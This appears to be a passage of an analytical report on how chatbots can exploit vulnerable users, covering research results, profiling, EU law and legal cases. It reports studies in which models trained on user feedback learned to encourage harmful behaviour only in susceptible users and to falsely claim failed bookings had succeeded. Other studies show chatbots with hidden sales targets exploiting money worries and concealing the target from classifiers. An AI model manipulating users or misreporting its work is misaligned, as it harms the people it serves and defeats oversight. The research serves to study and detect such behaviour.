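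Changing the system also has drawbacks. If software adds a five-second check to 50 emails per doctor each day, a department of 100 doctors loses almost seven hours of work daily. Doctors may also click through a check that appears every time. A hospital would do better to interrupt them only when a draft conflicts with the patient's record.

The main burden should therefore fall on whoever can remove the cause of the vulnerability, usually the developer or the employer. Users should still do the checks that only they can do, and their employer should give them time for them.

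### How the same knowledge can be turned round

Anything that helps a chatbot recognise a susceptible person can also help it exploit them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for fitting models to individuals, but concedes that a model which understands someone's emotional vulnerabilities could tailor manipulation to them.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training could produce such targeting without anyone intending it. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. In one setting, it acted as a therapist to simulated users tempted by violence, theft or drugs. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a minority, whom the researchers called "gameable", rewarded encouragement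 to give in to the temptation. Background notes contained clues about which kind of user the model was talking to, such as a remark that someone depended heavily on the therapist.

The training repeated a simple cycle:

1. The model talked to users, who gave especially good or bad replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
2. Training made replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the rejected ones less likely.
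3. The updated model talked to users again.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are gameable and approve only encouragement, while the other 980 approve only sound advice. A model that gives everyone sound advice gets 980 thumbs-up, and one that encourages everyone gets 20. A model that encourages only the gameable users and gives the rest sound advice gets all 1,000, so the training favours it, even though it gets only 20 more than the model that gives everyone sound advice.

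When 2% of users were gameable, the real model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and give the rest appropriate advice. The researchers report that this also happened when the notes did not describe gameable users as gullible.

The model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original on public benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (the tendency to tell people what they want to hear), so these standard tests missed the change. Benchmarks can miss harmful behaviour when their prompts lack the clues that trigger it.

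The obvious fixes worked only partly. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having another model filter out harmful conversations often helped, but it had a side effect in a separate task where the model's attempts to book tickets failed. Instead of learning to claim that the bookings had succeeded, as it did without the filter, the model learned to talk users out of booking.

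This result is now historical, from models much weaker than current ones. Language models supplied all the feedback, and the researchers accepted that some of their settings were unrealistic. However, harmful behaviour also emerged when they trained a model more than three times the size, and the incentive for it exists wherever some users reward replies that hurt them. In the Claude logs, some real users gave a thumbs-up to conversations that seemed to have misled them.

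### What researchers have found since

A company can get a similar effect without retraining a model. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied shop and service chatbots with a secret sales target. In its opening example, an airline customer who is very short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a target, the model recommended the refund 20 times out of 20. When instructed to promote the voucher, the model cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to choose the voucher.

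The researchers collected 619,600 replies from 15 models in 540 such situations. They first recorded which option each model preferred, then told it to promote the other one. Fourteen models did so, and 12 used customers' distress or money worries to promote it. To isolate the effect of a disclosure, they paired each customer with one who stated the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now". They also subtracted any difference that existed before the model was told which option to promote.

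| What the customer disclosed | Change in how often the nine open models exploited it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Money worries | +10.4 |
| Distress | +6.7 |
| Having nobody to talk to | No clear effect |
| Little knowledge of the subject | −3.4 |

The newest GPT model in the study, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the target in at most 2.1% of replies, so safeguards are possible. The newest Gemini model exploited money worries 21.6 percentage points more often than the matched statement.

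Outsiders can detect some of this behaviour. Trained classifiers that saw only the reply could tell an exploitative push from an ordinary one with 79% accuracy. But when the company told the chatbot to hide its target, the classifiers did little better than chance at telling whether a push came from the company's instructions or from the model itself. A regulator might therefore be able to show that a reply was exploitative but not who was responsible. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms require companies to register their chatbots' commercial goals.

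The study measured what chatbots wrote, and no customers made any decisions. The researchers cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o advisers had a hidden objective. People's odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful.

A field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found much weaker effects. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday tasks. For some of them, it argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about one percentage point in a vote. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

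The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never saw a mention. Those who saw the hidden arguments changed their views only slightly. People in this group were also more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it, so covert persuasion has a commercial cost.

These results are good evidence that a company could not quietly change a whole population's politics with a hidden instruction. They are weaker evidence about vulnerable individuals, because the chatbot did not look for susceptible people, and a few of them might barely affect the average. If 2% of users had moved by half a standard deviation and nobody else had moved, the average effect would have been 0.01 standard deviations, too small for the experiment to detect. People who already trusted the chatbot seemed to move more than others,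 but the difference could easily be due to chance.

A sales chatbot also has far more opportunities to influence people. Basic income seldom comes up when someone asks for a recipe, whereas a customer who asks about a refund has already started the conversation the company wants to influence. In this respect, the airline's chatbot is more like the single open conversation than the eight weeks of passing remarks.

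### A hard case: lonely users who check least

Suppose a company that runs a general chatbot finds that its lonely users check answers least often. It repeats the study with new users and confirms that lonely users also accept more wrong answers, at 40% compared with 30% for everyone else. The company has a million users, of whom 100,000 are lonely, and each user sees one important wrong answer a month. The company can warn the lonely users, limit their features, tell a regulator or try to sell them something.

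To warn lonely users or limit their features, the company must first identify them. Suppose 100,000 of its million users are lonely, and its software recognises 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the others. It will flag 80,000 lonely users and 90,000 others, so more than half of the users it flags will not be lonely, and it will miss 20,000 lonely users. The table compares giving a remedy only to flagged users with giving it to everyone, assuming the remedy halves the number of wrong answers people accept.

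| | Wrong answers accepted each month | Prevented if only flagged users get the remedy | Prevented if everyone gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely users | 40,000 | 16,000 | 20,000 |
| Other users | 270,000 | 13,500 | 135,000 |
| All users | 310,000 | 29,500 | 155,000 |

Lonely users are more likely to accept errors, but they account for only 13% of the accepted errors because they are a smaller group. Giving everyone the remedy prevents five times as many errors as targeting lonely users, helps more lonely people and labels nobody. Targeting would make more sense if the remedy were expensive or annoying, or if the difference in risk between the groups were much larger.

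A warning addressed to vulnerable users, such as "You seem lonely, so please check this answer", would hurt some people and confuse those whom the software had mislabelled. It would also reveal that the company had been assessing their private lives. The company could instead show every user a specific warning when an answer is uncertain or the stakes are high, perhaps with a source that takes a few seconds to check. Nobody has shown that the warning Orchinik and Rand used works for lonely people in particular.

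**Limiting vulnerable users' features.** The company could shorten lonely users' conversations or switch off the chatbot's memory. That might reduce dependence, but it could also take away something a housebound person values, based on a guess. This is paternalism (interfering with someone's choices for their own good), and it needs a better reason than a gap of ten percentage points. The company could instead offer the limits as optional settings for everyone. Imposing them is easier to defend when the danger is severe and immediate, as with a suicide plan, or when the user is a child.

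The company could tell a regulator about the risk to its lonely users. The regulator could then find out whether other companies' lonely users face the same risk and press all the companies to act, so that none would have to fear losing customers by acting alone. It would need the group's error rates, the study's methods and the results of any attempted fix, but not anyone's name or chats. The company should go to the regulator early if it can't fix the problem itself, or if its managers refuse to.

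A company may openly advertise a companionship service, and lonely people may reasonably buy it. But the company should not use its research to time offers for when a person probably won't check them, or to choose claims the person probably won't check. One test is whether customers would still buy if the company honestly explained why it was showing them the offer. The company would know that an explanation such as "We are showing you this because you mentioned that your evenings are long" would put many customers off.

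A company that labels users as vulnerable to protect them could later use those labels to sell to them, without collecting any new data. A label created to trigger a safety message would sit in a database that the marketing team could also search. If the company must keep such a label, it should bar commercial use, restrict access and delete the label after a short time.

### Stigma and consent to being profiled

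Organisations may keep using a person's trust profile long after it stops being accurate. An insurer might treat "rarely checks medical advice" as a reason to charge more, and a hospital might decide not to promote a doctor labelled "over-reliant". The label can also change how others interpret the same behaviour. A department may attribute a missed error to over-reliance if the doctor has the label, and to a busy night if not.

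Describing the situation instead of the person avoids much of this. "Doctors miss more omissions when nine drafts are waiting" directs the hospital's attention to the queue, whereas "Dr Shah over-relies on AI" directs it to Dr Shah, who may do well on a day shift.

Someone who agrees to use a chatbot has not agreed to let the company infer whether they are lonely. It would be better to ask for separate consent, with a plain description of the resulting profile, who can see it, and how to correct or delete it. Users should also be able to refuse without losing the service. Otherwise, people whose main companion is the chatbot would have little real choice, and they are the people the profile affects most.

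Even genuine consent has limits. People may agree to be profiled for safety but still object to a company using the same profile for advertising, and their circumstances may change before the company next asks for consent.

### What European law forbids

The EU AI Act bans the use of subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It also bans distorting behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities that arise from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply whether the distortion is the system's objective or just its effect, so a company could break them without meaning to. The practice must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide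 annual turnover, whichever is higher.

It isn't clear that loneliness alone counts as a specific social situation under the Act. The Act may protect an isolated 85-year-old because of age, but a lonely 40-year-old in good health may have to rely on the ban on manipulation. The harm from a misleading €10 upgrade may also be too small to count as significant, although repeated sales that drain someone's savings might qualify. Exploiting a poor customer's worries over $270, as with the airline's voucher, is plainly unfair, but a court might not call the harm significant.

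EU consumer law may cover some of the remaining cases. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive protects groups who are especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, if the trader could reasonably be expected to foresee the effect on them. A company whose own tests show that a group rarely checks the AI's claims would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the effect.

The AI Act also mentions automation bias by name, and requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of it. This duty is modest, because making a doctor aware of automation bias is much easier than reducing it, and the Act does not set a maximum rate of missed errors. Organisations that use high-risk systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

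These high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The EU's "digital omnibus", a package of amendments, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Many general chatbots and some simple transcription tools are not high-risk under the Act.

Data-protection law restricts the profile itself. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as their health, behaviour or performance at work. Several of its rules bear on lists of vulnerable users:

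- A company must have a lawful basis for the profile, and it can't freely reuse data collected for one purpose, such as safety, for an incompatible one, such as sales.
- Health data have extra protection, and often require explicit consent. This can include health information that a company infers, for example that a user is depressed.
- People can object to profiling for direct marketing, and the company must then stop.
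- People have a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them.

A hospital that wants to profile its doctors would usually need a lawful basis other than consent, because employees can't consent freely. It would also have to show that a list of named doctors was necessary, when totals for each shift might be enough.

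### The Character.AI sale and the suits against OpenAI

Character.AI, the companion service, announced bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the company had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. Bankruptcy made its users' conversations an asset that creditors might want to sell. TechSpot reported in November that 42 state attorneys general had objected to a sale of the chats.

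In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The company says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that the service will keep running and that user data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

The company's statement is a promise about a sale that still needs approval, and nothing in it suggests that the buyer plans to exploit anyone. The danger is that a new owner could work out from the chats who is vulnerable, without running any tests. A person who confided in a companion character may have disclosed their loneliness, their debts and the time of night when they feel worst. Excluding minors' data protects the group with the strongest claim to protection, but an adult in crisis may have written equally revealing messages.

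US bankruptcy law offers some protection. If a bankrupt company's privacy policy prohibited the transfer of personal information, the company can sell that information only if the sale is consistent with the policy or the court approves it after an independent privacy ombudsman is appointed. Users' protection therefore depends heavily on what the policy promised. A court could go further by letting users delete their chats before the transfer, or by approving the sale only if the buyer agrees not to use old conversations for advertising or profiling.

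The suits against OpenAI raise the different question of what a company owes users whom its product may put at risk. Eight state attorneys general sued on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

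The states still have to prove these allegations. Simulated conversations can't show what happened to the people in the complaints, so the company's own records would be more useful. If it had tested how children or delusional users responded, a court could compare the results with the company's public statements.

That prospect gives companies a reason not to test, because finding vulnerable users creates evidence against them, and they can plead ignorance if they never look. It would be better to require companies to test for foreseeable risks, and to count fixing problems promptly in their favour, than to protect every internal test from the courts. That protection would also cover companies that found a danger and ignored it.

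### What to publish

Researchers who find a security flaw in software usually tell the developer first and publish the details after it has had time to issue a fix. A similar custom could be useful for findings about vulnerable users, though the comparison is imperfect because a developer can't remedy loneliness or exhaustion with a software update. A developer can still change how its chatbot responds to a lonely user, and a hospital can shorten the queue of drafts.

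Testers should normally publish the type of system, the situation, the kind of error, the failure rates with their uncertainty, how many groups they compared, and which remedies failed. Even totals can identify people if a group is small. If a hospital department has three junior doctors on nights and a report says "night-shift juniors" missed 60% of errors, their colleagues will know exactly who they are. The hospital could combine several departments or describe the shift without the grade.

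Testers should share some details only with those who can fix the problem: the wording that most reliably misleads a vulnerable group, software that picks such people out of ordinary conversations, and conversations that could identify a participant. A developer may need the wording to reproduce the failure, and a regulator may need it to check the repair. Neither should receive names unless someone is in immediate danger. If the developer does nothing by an agreed date, testers can publish the finding without the wording.

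The same material can sometimes serve both attack and defence. Jiang and colleagues plan to release their data and code so that others can audit chatbots, but a dishonest company could use them to learn which replies escape detection. Varied examples also improve detectors. Training on several kinds of instruction, including hidden ones, raised the classifiers' score for linking a push to a hidden target from 53% to 84% (chance is 50%) on models they had not seen. Outside auditors would struggle to build such detectors if every research team kept its examples private.

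The case for publishing is strongest for general findings. Companies with millions of conversations can learn which users check AI answers least whether or not academics publish, so secrecy would mostly keep that knowledge from users, regulators and smaller developers. Publishing also lets other researchers challenge a false result before it is used to label people as vulnerable.
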